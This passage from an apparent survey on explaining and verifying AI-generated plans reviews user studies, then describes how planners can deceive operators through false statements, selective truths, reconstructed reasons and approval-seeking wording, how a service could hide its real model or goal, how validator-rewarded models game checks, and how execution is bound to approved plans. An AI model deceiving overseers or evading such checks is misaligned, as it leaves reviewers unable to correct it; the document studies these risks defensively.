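Palod and colleagues' experiment separates persuasion from help more directly than most of the others, although it used exam answers rather than plans. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

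| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% | – |
| the model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% | 57% |
| a summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% | 64% |
| an argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% | 83% |
| arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 72% |

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before it answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw no explanation accepted wrong answers most often. Traces made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones, and summaries made them accept more right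 answers and fewer wrong ones.

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for right answers. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain either this rise or the 7-point fall with two-sided arguments, which are promising but unproven.

People judged answers less accurately when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they rated the trace as unhelpful. The one-sided argument received the best ratings, although it led people to accept wrong answers most often.

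We should not expect these percentages to hold for symbolic plans. A language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, whereas a program computes a plan's causal links from the domain model, and a validator can reject an invalid plan. But an operator who cannot see the ridge is in much the same position as the exam participants when judging whether the domain model is true. The results apply more directly when a language model writes the explanation.

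The two-sided format could also be adapted to plans. A program could give the purpose of each step and list what might make the plan fail. For example, it could output, "This plan works only if the ridge is still sunlit when the rover arrives."

### Where the results agree and clash

| Study | People analysed | Comparison | Bad cases? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, second experiment | 27 | three kinds of correction | no unworkable plans | most who asked judged correctly |
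| Fouilhé and colleagues | 131 | templates or conversation | no | similar scores, conversation rated more helpful |
| Winikoff | 104 | full, contrastive or no explanation | no | no clear benefit over no explanation |
| *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation* | 99 | plan with or without alternatives | half | odds of a correct judgement 3.8 times higher |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | plan with or without a verdict and reasons | half of the GPT-4o plans | accuracy up from 76% to 88% |
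| Siu and colleagues | 62 | three ways of presenting constraints | half | 45% correct, no significant effect of format |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 | four kinds of explanation or none | half | more right answers accepted, mixed effect on wrong ones |

Across the studies, ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. People rated the conversational interface more highly without scoring better, and trust stayed the same when Chen and colleagues' explanations improved accuracy. People also tend to accept routes and constraints that they should reject. They found it harder to recognise routes with the wrong priorities than good routes, and harder to recognise constraints that allowed a loss than valid ones.

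The main conflict in these results is that comparing routes helped people a lot, while explaining BDI agents had no clear benefit. The two experiments measured different things, since Winikoff asked about trust and confidence and included no wrong actions for people to detect. The route explanations also suited their task better because they gave participants the quantities they needed to decide, while Winikoff's gave reasons that may not have answered any question readers had.

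### A design for testing an explanation tool

The following design tests whether a tool helps the toy rover's operators reject bad plans.

**The faults in the test plans should be ones that a validator would miss.** If a validator will check every plan anyway, there is little point in testing whether people can find an inapplicable step. The participants' briefing should contain enough true information to expose each fault.

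| Planted fault | Plan shown | What the briefing says |
|---|---|---|
| warm-arm lacks its sunlight condition | warm the arm at the base, drive to the crater, sample | only sunlight can warm the arm while the lamp is broken |
| "ridge sunlit" is out of date | the usual plan of cost 6 | the ridge is in shadow after noon, and the rover leaves at one |
| the goal omits the return | the usual plan of cost 6 | the rover must be back at base by night |

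**The planted faults should be plausible.** *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, showed every participant the same plans, with planted errors (missing, needless and wrong steps) that an AI system could realistically produce. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) describes a kitchen game that sometimes suggests an action for a later meal instead of the best action, which is harder to notice than an absurd suggestion such as throwing a steak on the floor. The tool under test should generate its explanations from the faulty model, as it would in real use, because explanations written by the researchers might reveal the fault.

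Pairing each bad plan with a good one lets researchers cancel out differences in task difficulty. For example, the plan for the shaded ridge becomes good if the briefing says that the rover leaves at nine. Half of the participants see the good version and half see the bad one.

Everyone in the study should receive the same briefing and the plan, but only a randomly chosen group should also get the explanations. A third group could get a list of the facts the plan depends on instead of explanations, to test whether the full tool is better than a checklist. The analysis should include people who were given explanations but never opened them, since a tool does not help users who ignore it.

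The test should put participants under realistic time pressure. The evaluator should find out how long real reviewers have and set one time limit for the whole batch of plans, so that reading a long explanation of one plan leaves less time for the others, as it would at work.

Evaluators should measure participants' decisions before asking for their opinions. Participants accept or reject each plan and identify the fault in any plan they reject, so that a lucky rejection does not count as finding the error. The program records how long each decision takes. Afterwards, participants rate their confidence, understanding and trust. To test understanding, the evaluator can then remove the explanations and ask what the rover would do in a new situation.

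**Participants.** Suppose the plan-only group accepts 30% of the bad plans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, each group needs about 90 independent judgements of bad plans. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so if each person judges five bad plans and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1.8 times as many judgements, from about 33 people. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 127 people per group. Participants should include people who do the real job, since volunteers may know too little about rovers to recognise a false statement about one.

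Making half of the plans bad provides plenty of data, but it also puts the operators on their guard. The test is worth repeating with one bad plan in twenty, to see whether they still read the explanations critically after a long run of good plans.

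## Recognising misleading and selective explanations

An operator who accepts a bad plan after reading its explanation may have read an honest explanation carelessly, or the explanation may have misled her. Four kinds of explanation can mislead, and each arises when an ordinary explanation method is used without one of its constraints.

| Kind | Example with the toy rover | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
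| false statement | "A rockfall has blocked the direct track", when the track is open | every statement must agree with the planner's model |
| selective truth | "Warming the arm takes sunlight", which leaves the operator wrong about the lamp | the plan must still look right after she learns more |
| reconstructed reason | "The rover goes to the ridge for the sunlight", when it was only repeating last week's route | the reason must have played a part in choosing the plan |
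| pleasing explanation | "The ridge route is the sensible choice", because users rate such answers highly | the program must choose by content, not by popularity |

### How a lie can beat the truth

In model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine what a program could do without that rule.

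Take the operator who thinks that the rover can warm its arm anywhere, that the lamp works and that it needs a missing cable. She expects the rover to warm its arm at the base and take the direct track to the crater, at a cost of 5. If the program tells her that a rockfall has blocked that track, every route to the crater in her model goes over the ridge and costs at least 4. Warming and sampling add 1 each, so no plan can cost less than 6, however the rover warms its arm. The planner's plan costs 6, so it looks optimal to her, and it will still look optimal whatever she learns about the sun, the lamp or the cable.

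| Explanation | Statements | True? | Plan looks optimal | Still does after any further truth about sun, lamp and cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunlight | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| sunlight and lamp | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| rockfall | 1 | no | yes | yes |

A program rewarded for short explanations that need no follow-up would choose the rockfall explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example has the same structure. A robot has to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building, and its supervisor asks why it is taking such a roundabout path. An honest answer must mention rubble in two places, but the false claim that one door is blocked would be enough to justify the path.

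The lie does harm later if the rover's operator wants both the sample and the rover back at base. She will think this takes 10 units of energy, because she believes the rover has to return over the ridge, when it actually takes 9. With a budget of 9 units, she would give up a goal that the rover could have achieved.

Lies can also make a bad plan look optimal. The plan of cost 9 visits the crater before the ridge, and no set of true corrections can make it look optimal. But if the program correctly tells the operator about the sunlight and falsely adds that a rockfall has closed the road from the base to the ridge, she will find no better plan.

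Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that lying takes more computation than telling the truth. The three true corrections have only 8 combinations, whereas a liar could have about a trillion to consider with two models of 20 statements each. This is weak protection, since a program looking for a single false statement has only a few dozen candidates to try. They also write that such deception has to be programmed deliberately. That holds for a search restricted to true corrections, but a program trained on users' approval has no such restriction. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie without reference to intent, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little pressure towards truth. By that definition, a language model could learn to lie about plans without anyone intending it to.

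### Omissions, invented reasons and popular answers

Omission is the one form of deception that Chakraborti and Kambhampati find in existing methods. A shortest explanation deliberately leaves some of the user's mistakes in place, and she will base later decisions on them. The operator who hears only about the sunlight may send an engineer to find a cable that the lamp doesn't need. (Chakraborti and Kambhampati reserve the term "lie of omission" for something stronger, in which the robot denies that part of its model exists, for example by saying that there is no door. In the table above, that counts as a false statement.)

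Reconstructed reasons are harder to judge. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that one could call any after-the-fact explanation a lie if the model it describes played no part in the decision. This seems too strict for symbolic plans. Causal links recovered from a finished plan correctly show how the plan works in the model, however it was produced. They mislead only when a program presents them as the history of the decision, because people use that history to predict what will happen next. If the rover is repeating last week's route, it will go to the ridge again even after someone repairs the lamp, but an operator who believed the sunlight explanation would expect it to take the direct track.

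In their survey of explainable planning, Chakraborti and colleagues note that several explanations may be equally short and that users value them differently, so a program might reasonably offer the one people prefer. But they warn that a program that learns directly from users' reactions, without a model of what users believe, may learn to give whatever explanation satisfies them, whether or not it is true.

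Recent experiments outside planning suggest that this danger is real. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses persuasive explanations for a good cause, to steer people towards greener products. It also cites evidence that some users feel a system is transparent just because they know an explanation is available, even if they don't read it.

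### When people accept white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about deception in an imaginary search of a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 had a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and 48 had a robot teammate. Everyone rated three kinds of deception on a five-point scale.

| Deception | Purpose | Reaction |
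|---|---|---|
| falsely report that an area is clear | steer the teammate to another area | opinion split into two camps in all three groups |
| say that one door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble | explain a roundabout path quickly | mostly favourable, with about 60% in favour when the teammate was a robot |
| block the teammate's path | make the teammate open a locked door | mixed for a human teammate, about 60% in favour for a robot |

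The researchers then added that the teammate would probably find out. Support for the white lie about the door disappeared, except when the victim was a robot. Opinions on the false report hardly changed.

Participants also judged the explanation that two parts of the building did not connect, which was true but had played no part in the planning. Only 15% of the first group objected, and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when a robot received it.

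*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019) reports the same survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The high figures for robot teammates concern lying to a robot, whereas a planner explains itself to a human operator. The second group is therefore the relevant one, and its overall answers were almost identical to those about human teammates. With about 50 people per group, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The questions also stated that the deception helped the team, which is in doubt in practice.

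In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three stories and rate the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100. A care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon averaged +22.7. A robot that pretended to be sore after lifting a couch averaged −39.3, and a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest averaged −74.6. Those who defended the care robot mostly said that it had prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. The stories differ in setting, victim and motive, so the study cannot show which of these affected the ratings. But the results give little support to a lie whose main benefit is a shorter explanation.

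### Should a planner be allowed to lie?

The case for allowing deception rests on its benefits. During a rescue, a full explanation may take too long to send or to understand, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a simpler, false one could help the team. *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) reviews similar arguments. One is that a machine could deceive ethically if it could tell helpful purposes from malicious ones. Another draws on an experiment in which people cooperated more with bots that hid that they were bots than with bots that disclosed it.

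Brevity is a weaker reason for lying than it seems. In the rover's case, the true statement about sunlight is as short as the lie. When the true explanation is long, the robot can say that the detour is necessary and send the reasons later.

Supporters also appeal to medicine, where doctors have long withheld bad news and prescribed placebos. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss this precedent, but much of what they report counts against it. Support for deceiving patients has fallen considerably. Placebos depend on trust, which declines as the practice becomes known. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Doctors can at least say that they deceive patients to help them recover their independence, but this justification does not apply to robots.

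Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider having a team consent to white lies in advance, but expect this to affect later dealings between people and machines. An operator who has agreed to occasional lies has a reason to doubt every explanation. Sarkadi and colleagues cite evidence that well-meant lies can increase trust in the liar's kindness but damage trust in the liar's integrity, which a reviewer depends on.

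The planner may also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues mention faulty sensors and outdated information, and think people could judge a robot more harshly for lying than for making an honest mistake. A lie also makes the mistake harder to find. If the program reports that the lamp is broken, an operator who repaired it this morning can object, but she has no reason to mention the lamp if the program falsely reports a rockfall instead.

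*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that the answer depends on whether the setting invites trust. Negotiators may expect each other to bluff. Someone who has to approve a plan needs the facts in order to decide, so a lie defeats the purpose of asking her. Programs that explain plans for approval should therefore not be allowed to lie. It is also unsafe to let a language model decide when to make an exception. Rogers (2024) found that most models' answers about whether a robot should lie resembled people's in a high-risk situation, but generally did not in low-risk ones, where white lies are most tempting.

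### Checking an explanation

The simplest defence is to compare each stated fact with the domain model and the initial state. The claim about the rockfall fails this check because, in the model, the rover can drive from the base to the crater. If the explanation is in ordinary language, a person or program must first translate it into statements that can be compared with the model, and may make errors in doing so. Phrases such as "the sensible choice" correspond to nothing in the model, so the checker should mark them as unsupported.

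Selective explanations pass this test because everything in them is true. To catch them, a program can add the omitted facts to the user model and check whether the plan still looks optimal. It has to try different combinations of facts. After the sunlight explanation, for example, the plan still looks optimal if the operator learns about both the cable and the lamp, but not if she learns only about the cable. With *n* omitted facts, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to test. An alternative is to omit less. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* aims to reconcile everything the robot and the person believe, which makes the explanation longer.

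Neither test can replace the other. Adding facts about the sun, the lamp and the cable does not show that the rockfall claim is misleading; only comparing the claim with the model does.

A reviewer can test whether a stated reason influenced the plan by changing the relevant fact and running the planner again. If sunlight was the reason for visiting the ridge, an optimal planner will stop sending the rover there once the lamp works, because the direct plan costs only 5. If the route stays the same, the explanation was reconstructed afterwards. A planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans might keep the old route for other reasons, so one such test is not conclusive.

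Measuring the effect of persuasive wording requires an experiment with people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a suitable design. Participants see AI predictions alone or with neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations, and the experimenters measure how often participants follow the AI separately from how often they are right. An evaluator could reject any wording that makes people accept more bad plans.

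A separate program that is not rewarded for winning the user's approval should produce the explanation, or at least check it. This program needs the exact files the planner used. To check a claim that the plan is optimal, it also needs a planner or a certificate of optimality.

### Where the checks fail

All the comparisons with the domain model inherit its errors. If a rockfall has blocked the direct track and nobody has updated the file, the checker will reject a true warning and approve the false statement that the track is open. People who know the situation need a way to object. RADAR, a decision-support system that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, lets its user accept or refuse each correction separately. In their firefighting example, the system explains that the fire chief must be alerted before either rescuers or big engines can go out. The commander accepts this for the rescuers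 but rejects it for the engines. The system then makes a new plan, which helps only if the commander is right.

Explanations can also mislead when the model is hidden from the user. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service that explains its decisions about people to a nightclub bouncer who gives a polite excuse for a discriminatory refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user cannot trust a single explanation, because the service can invent an acceptable rule that leads to the same decision and explain that rule instead. Users can ask many questions and look for contradictions, but they found that the chance of catching the lie this way was low in practical settings.

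Their proof concerns classifiers, but a planning service could use the same trick by planning with one domain model and handing over another in which the plan also looks optimal. Every stated fact would then pass the check. Operators can reduce the risk by writing the domain model themselves, or by obtaining it before they submit a task and running their own planner on it. They can also compare what the service tells different people, and watch whether the rover's behaviour contradicts it, for example by driving along a track the service said was blocked.

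A plan can mislead even without an explanation. In one of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's scenes, a robot is sent to photograph the swimming pool, but its real goal is to relax there. It takes the path its supervisor expects, so she asks no questions. She has no false statement to check, and only the planner's own task file would reveal the real goal.

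## Checking and explaining agents whose models are learned

Many agents have no task file for a reviewer to read. The toy rover's controller could be a neural network trained in a simulator until it reliably collected samples. The rover might still drive to the ridge first, but no file would record that sampling needs a warm arm. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, learned systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary.

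*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for answering contrastive questions about such agents. The method requires only the ability to try out actions in the agent's model of the task, which may be a simulator or a neural network. From these trials, it learns the small part of a domain model needed to answer the question, in terms the user has supplied.

### Finding the missing precondition

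The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "arm warm" or "mast folded", and gives examples of states with and without each one. A program then trains a classifier for each concept to detect whether it is present in a state.

The user then proposes a foil, which here is a complete alternative plan, and the program runs it in the simulator. If the foil is at least as good as the agent's plan, the agent can switch to it. Otherwise, the foil either fails at some action or costs more. (A foil that misses the goal counts as failing at an extra last action that works only in goal states.)

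Suppose the operator proposes "drive from base to crater, sample", and sampling fails in the simulator. The program looks for the reason as follows:

1. List the concepts that are absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Collect nearby states by taking random walks from states in the plan and the foil.
3. Try the failed action in each of them. If it works, cross off every listed concept that is absent there, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
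4. When the sampling budget runs out, report a concept that is still on the list. If the list becomes empty earlier, report that the user's vocabulary cannot explain the failure.

| State in which sampling works | Crossed off | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| none tried yet | – | arm warm, lamp works, mast folded |
| arm warm, lamp broken, mast folded | lamp works | arm warm, mast folded |
| arm warm, lamp broken, mast raised | mast folded | arm warm |

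The answer is that sampling failed because the arm was not warm.

This procedure can mistake something that always accompanies a precondition for the precondition itself. While the lamp is broken, the arm can be warm only after a visit to the ridge. If the operator had also listed "ridge dust on the wheels", and the dust never came off, that concept would be present in every state where sampling works. The program might then report that sampling needs dusty wheels. More random walks would not help, because none could reach a state with a warm arm and clean wheels.

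If the foil works but costs more, the program looks for concepts that account for the cost. For a set of concepts *K* and an action *a*, it estimates

*c*(*K*, *a*) = the lowest cost of *a* in any state where all the concepts in *K* are present.

It needs one such bound for each step of the foil, and the bounds must add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. It tries bounds with a single concept first and adds more concepts only if necessary. In one example, a game character jumps over a skull and reaches a key at a total cost of 20, and the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull. The program answers that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. Since the program estimates the lowest cost from samples, the true minimum may be lower than the bound it gives.

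### Confidence and classifier errors

A concept that is present almost everywhere will stay on the list whether or not the action needs it. The program therefore calculates how likely each concept is to be a precondition. If this probability was *q*, and the concept is present in a share *p* of nearby states, then seeing the action work with the concept present raises the probability to

*q* / (*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)).

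Starting from 0.5, a single observation raises the probability to 0.91 for a concept present in 10% of states, but only to 0.53 for one present in 90%. Raising the common concept's probability to 0.91 takes 22 such observations. The formula assumes that a concept the action doesn't need is no more common where the action works than elsewhere. Ridge dust violates this assumption, so the program would assign a higher and higher probability to the wrong answer as observations accumulate.

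If the classifier misses a warm arm just once in a state where sampling works, the program permanently removes the true precondition, "arm warm", from its list. With a classifier that misses 1% of warm arms, "arm warm" would survive 100 successful trials only 37% of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues found that some of their less accurate classifiers led the program to eliminate the true precondition and leave the list empty. In the version they tested, the program therefore weights each observation according to the classifier's measured reliability and drops a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

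### Tests in two games

They tested the method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of *Sokoban*, in which a player pushes a box to a target. They chose the concepts for the Atari game themselves, but had students who had played *Sokoban* propose the concepts for that game, which is a fairer test. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the program found the intended explanation in every case.

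Its confidence varied much more. It was above 0.99 for the cost explanations in *Sokoban*, but about 0.5 for the three questions about the first Atari screen, where the missing preconditions were very common concepts. A user who accepted only explanations with a confidence above 0.8 would have rejected three of the four correct answers about the Atari game.

In a preference study, 19 of 20 students found it more useful to be told the missing precondition than to be told only that the action had failed. For cost explanations, the number who preferred the concepts to a list of step costs is 16 of 20 in the main text but 14 in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because a result of 14 or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

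Another group of students played a *Sokoban* game in which a switch had to be on before the box would move. After each failed action, some saw the missing precondition and others saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a neural network.

| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing precondition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
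| saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

Nobody played without an explanation, so the experiment can't rule out that the maps slowed people down. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants did not report having looked at the explanation. The precondition nearly revealed the solution. The experiment shows that people learned the rules of the game faster, but it doesn't show that they understood an agent that plays it.

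### The agent's reasons or the rules of its environment

The method gets its answers by trying actions in the task model and never examines how the agent chose its plan. "Sampling needs a warm arm" is true in the rover's simulator whichever controller is driving. If the network has only learned to head for the brightest place in view, it will go to the ridge, and the explanation will correctly describe why the direct route would have failed. But the need for a warm arm will be a reconstructed reason that played no part in the network's choice.

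Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model, and warn that people may otherwise give it undeserved trust. They say the assumption is unnecessary when a person and an agent are working out a plan together, because knowing why one plan is better than another helps however the agent arrived at its proposal. People who want to predict the agent should also test it with a working lamp. The simulator may also be wrong about the real rover, which would make even the description of the task false.

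*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Soni that sorts users into types, learns which explanations work for each, and must infer a new user's type during the conversation. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that concept-based methods typically need a ready-made vocabulary or labelled data, and instead explains behaviour with representative examples.

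Two other approaches build the explanation into the agent. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks human-readable concepts by how much they matter to the agent's decisions, then has the agent use them to decide. The agent in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) consists of readable predicates, weighted rules and a record of what actions do. A test program starts the real environment and the agent's symbolic model from matching states, runs the same actions in both and compares the results. A reviewer of such an agent reads the same rules that select its actions, so the ridge-seeking habit would be visible. However, the agent can use only what its vocabulary can express.

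### Three uses of a validator with language models

A language model that writes plans also keeps its knowledge of actions in a neural network, but its output is a list of actions that a validator can check against a domain model. Developers use validators in three ways.

| Use | What the validator supplies | Assurance about the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| rejecting plans | a verdict | every accepted plan is valid in the domain model |
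| repairing plans | the first failed step | the same, if the validator also checks the repaired plan |
| rewarding training | a score | none |

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models 50 tasks in plain English, ten of which had no solution. The models either wrote a whole plan or acted step by step in a simulation, where they could query the current state but an inapplicable action ended the attempt. VAL then checked the results against PDDL files that the models never saw.

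| | Result |
|---|---|
| solvable tasks solved, best setup writing a whole plan | 78% |
| solvable tasks solved, best setup acting step by step | 40% |
| attempts that recognised an unsolvable task | 9% |
| actions preceded by a check of the current state | 7% |

An agent that acts step by step could write a whole plan first and then carry it out, so the environment did not cause the drop from 78% to 40%. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic barely changed the share of attempts that ended in an inapplicable action (66%, compared with 67%). The critic had only the same information as the first copy and could not query the state, whereas a validator computes the state.

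These failure rates are out of date. They come from versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which the researchers chose because they don't reason at length before answering. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on rearranging towers of blocks. The model found the shortest possible plans for some tasks with over 100 goal blocks, while the conventional planner LAMA reached its limit at about 25. Across all the tasks, which had up to 220 goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% and found a shortest plan for 21%. As tasks grew, it began to fail on some while still solving others of similar size, so success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues.

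The wording of a planning task can matter as much as its size. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates in a blocks domain without changing the tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, and the language model never declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro did better when Bohnet and colleagues disguised their tasks as abstract graph puzzles, but it started failing at about 90 goal blocks. Unfamiliar names don't affect a validator, so it is especially useful for a new machine with its own terminology.

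**Repairing plans.** *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) uses the first failed step in a plan to improve the prompt. A verifier finds the step, a symbolic program works out the correct answer for that state, and the method adds a one-line example to the prompt. If a language model's plan told the rover to take a sample while its arm was cold, the new example would show that a rover in the crater with a cold arm can only drive to the base or the ridge.

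One paper tested DeepSeek V3 on routes through a small grid with walls. It calls a plan "valid" if it breaks no rules; the usual planning term for this is "executable".

| Method | Executable plans | Plans that also reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 characters of complete example solutions | 21% | 9% |
| best alternative, a vote among five answers | 59% | 45% |
| 2,000 characters of one-step corrections | 89% | 89% |

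The corrections came from 60 training tasks, and the model then worked without the verifier. However, 11% of the plans still broke a rule, and finding them would require another check.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten planning domains. In one version, VAL checked the model's plans during training and its results set the reward: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that ran but missed the goal, 0 for a syntax error and −0.1 for an unsatisfied precondition. A plan with a syntax error therefore scored higher than a well-formed plan with an unsatisfied precondition.

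| Training | Valid plans, familiar domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| imitating a planner's plans | 82.9% | 0% |
| brief imitation, then VAL's scores | 78.1% | 0% |

In the new domains, both versions mostly wrote applicable actions, but their plans wandered or looped. The study tested one small model on only two new domains, so it can't show whether larger models have the same gap. It does show that a high validator score in training is weak evidence that a model will plan well for an unfamiliar machine.

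A model rewarded for passing a validator will also tend to learn whatever passes, including plans that exploit a missing precondition or a bug like the one that made VAL confuse two facts. Using the validator only to reject plans does not carry this risk. The final check after such training should therefore use a different validator, and people should review the domain model separately, particularly if a language model wrote it.

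### From a checked plan to what the agent does

A validator checks a list of actions, but an agent with its own judgement may not follow that list. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that call software tools, for example to look up a record and then update it. They compared agents that followed an unchecked plan with agents whose plan had passed a check, and recorded whether every call was executable when the agent made it.

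| GPT-5.4, 200 tasks per benchmark | Task succeeded | Every call executable |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, unchecked plan | 94% | 47% |
| BFCL, checked plan | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox, unchecked plan | 69% | 48% |
| ToolSandbox, checked plan | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, success rates alone would not have shown the difference, because most agents with unchecked plans recovered from their invalid calls. An invalid call does no harm if the software refuses it, but a rover that tries to sample with a cold arm might break its drill.

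Checking plans did not consistently help on a third benchmark, in which agents served airline and retail customers. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans made in advance became outdated as customers replied. The checker was a language model, so its approval was weaker evidence that a plan was valid than a validator's approval would have been. The study did not measure whether agents followed their plans. It counted any executable sequence as a success, even if the agent had abandoned the checked plan at the first call.

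In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) traced commands from the operator's words to the movements of twenty simulated robots. They separated four questions and stressed that a positive answer to one implies nothing about the others.

| Question | How the system checks it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan well formed? | by inspecting its fields | it asks for the wrong thing |
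| Does it match the command? | with a few rules about assignments and goals | the robots may not fit through the route |
| Can the robots get there? | with a route planner | they may not arrive |
| Did the required events happen? | by sampling the robots' positions | a robot may have carried nothing |

In one session, the operator asked for a column. The plan passed the format check but described a line of robots side by side, about 4.5 metres wide. The robots had already formed the line when the route planner found no way through for it. In another run, the route planner reported that all agents had arrived while robot 0 was still at its starting point. Replanning had dropped robot 0 from the list, so the report was correct only for the remaining robots.

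Safety checks also changed plans after the language model had written them. One removed the second of two robots sent to collect the same cargo. Another gave two robots with the same destination separate ones, 0.75 metres to either side of it and still inside the original delivery zone. Both changes were sensible, but anyone who had approved the plan before these checks would have approved a different plan from the one the robots carried out.

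All 18 runs in the main series completed their tasks, but two of them replaced runs that had failed before a software change. The study therefore shows that these mismatches occur but does not establish how often.

### Binding execution to the approved plan

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that a validator should intercept inapplicable actions before the agent carries them out, and Rezaeian and colleagues suggest a similar check after each proposed call. Neither study tested such a check, and it would not ensure that the agent follows an approved plan. Suppose people have approved the rover's plan of cost 6, but the agent instead tries to drive straight from the base to the crater. That action is applicable, so the check would allow it.

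For an approval to constrain the rover, a separate program has to stand between the agent and the motors, and work roughly as follows:

1. Before the start, confirm that the plan, domain model and goal are exactly the files people approved, for example by comparing digital fingerprints.
2. Let an action through only if it is the next step of the approved plan and its preconditions hold in the observed state.
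3. If the agent or any other program proposes something different, put the rover in a safe state and send the new plan for validation and approval.
4. At the end, compare the observed state with the original goal, including anything that replanning has dropped.

The agent must have no other way to control the motors and no permission to edit the approved files. Otherwise it could add "lamp works" to the initial state, and the validator could accept a plan that fails. The safe state also needs approval in advance, since stopping halfway down a slope may be worse than continuing.

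Binding is simplest when the approved plan is the file of commands, as with the Mars drives that Claude planned. It is harder when circumstances change during execution, as they did with the airline and retail customers. If every deviation needs a new approval, the reviewers may be overwhelmed or start approving without reading. They can instead approve limits, as the Perseverance team does with its time windows. The program then checks each action against the limits rather than a fixed list, and the reviewers have to consider every plan the limits allow. For the toy rover, they could permit any valid plan that costs at most 6 and uses only the three known roads. If someone repaired the lamp and updated the initial state, the rover could then switch to the plan of cost 5 without new approval.
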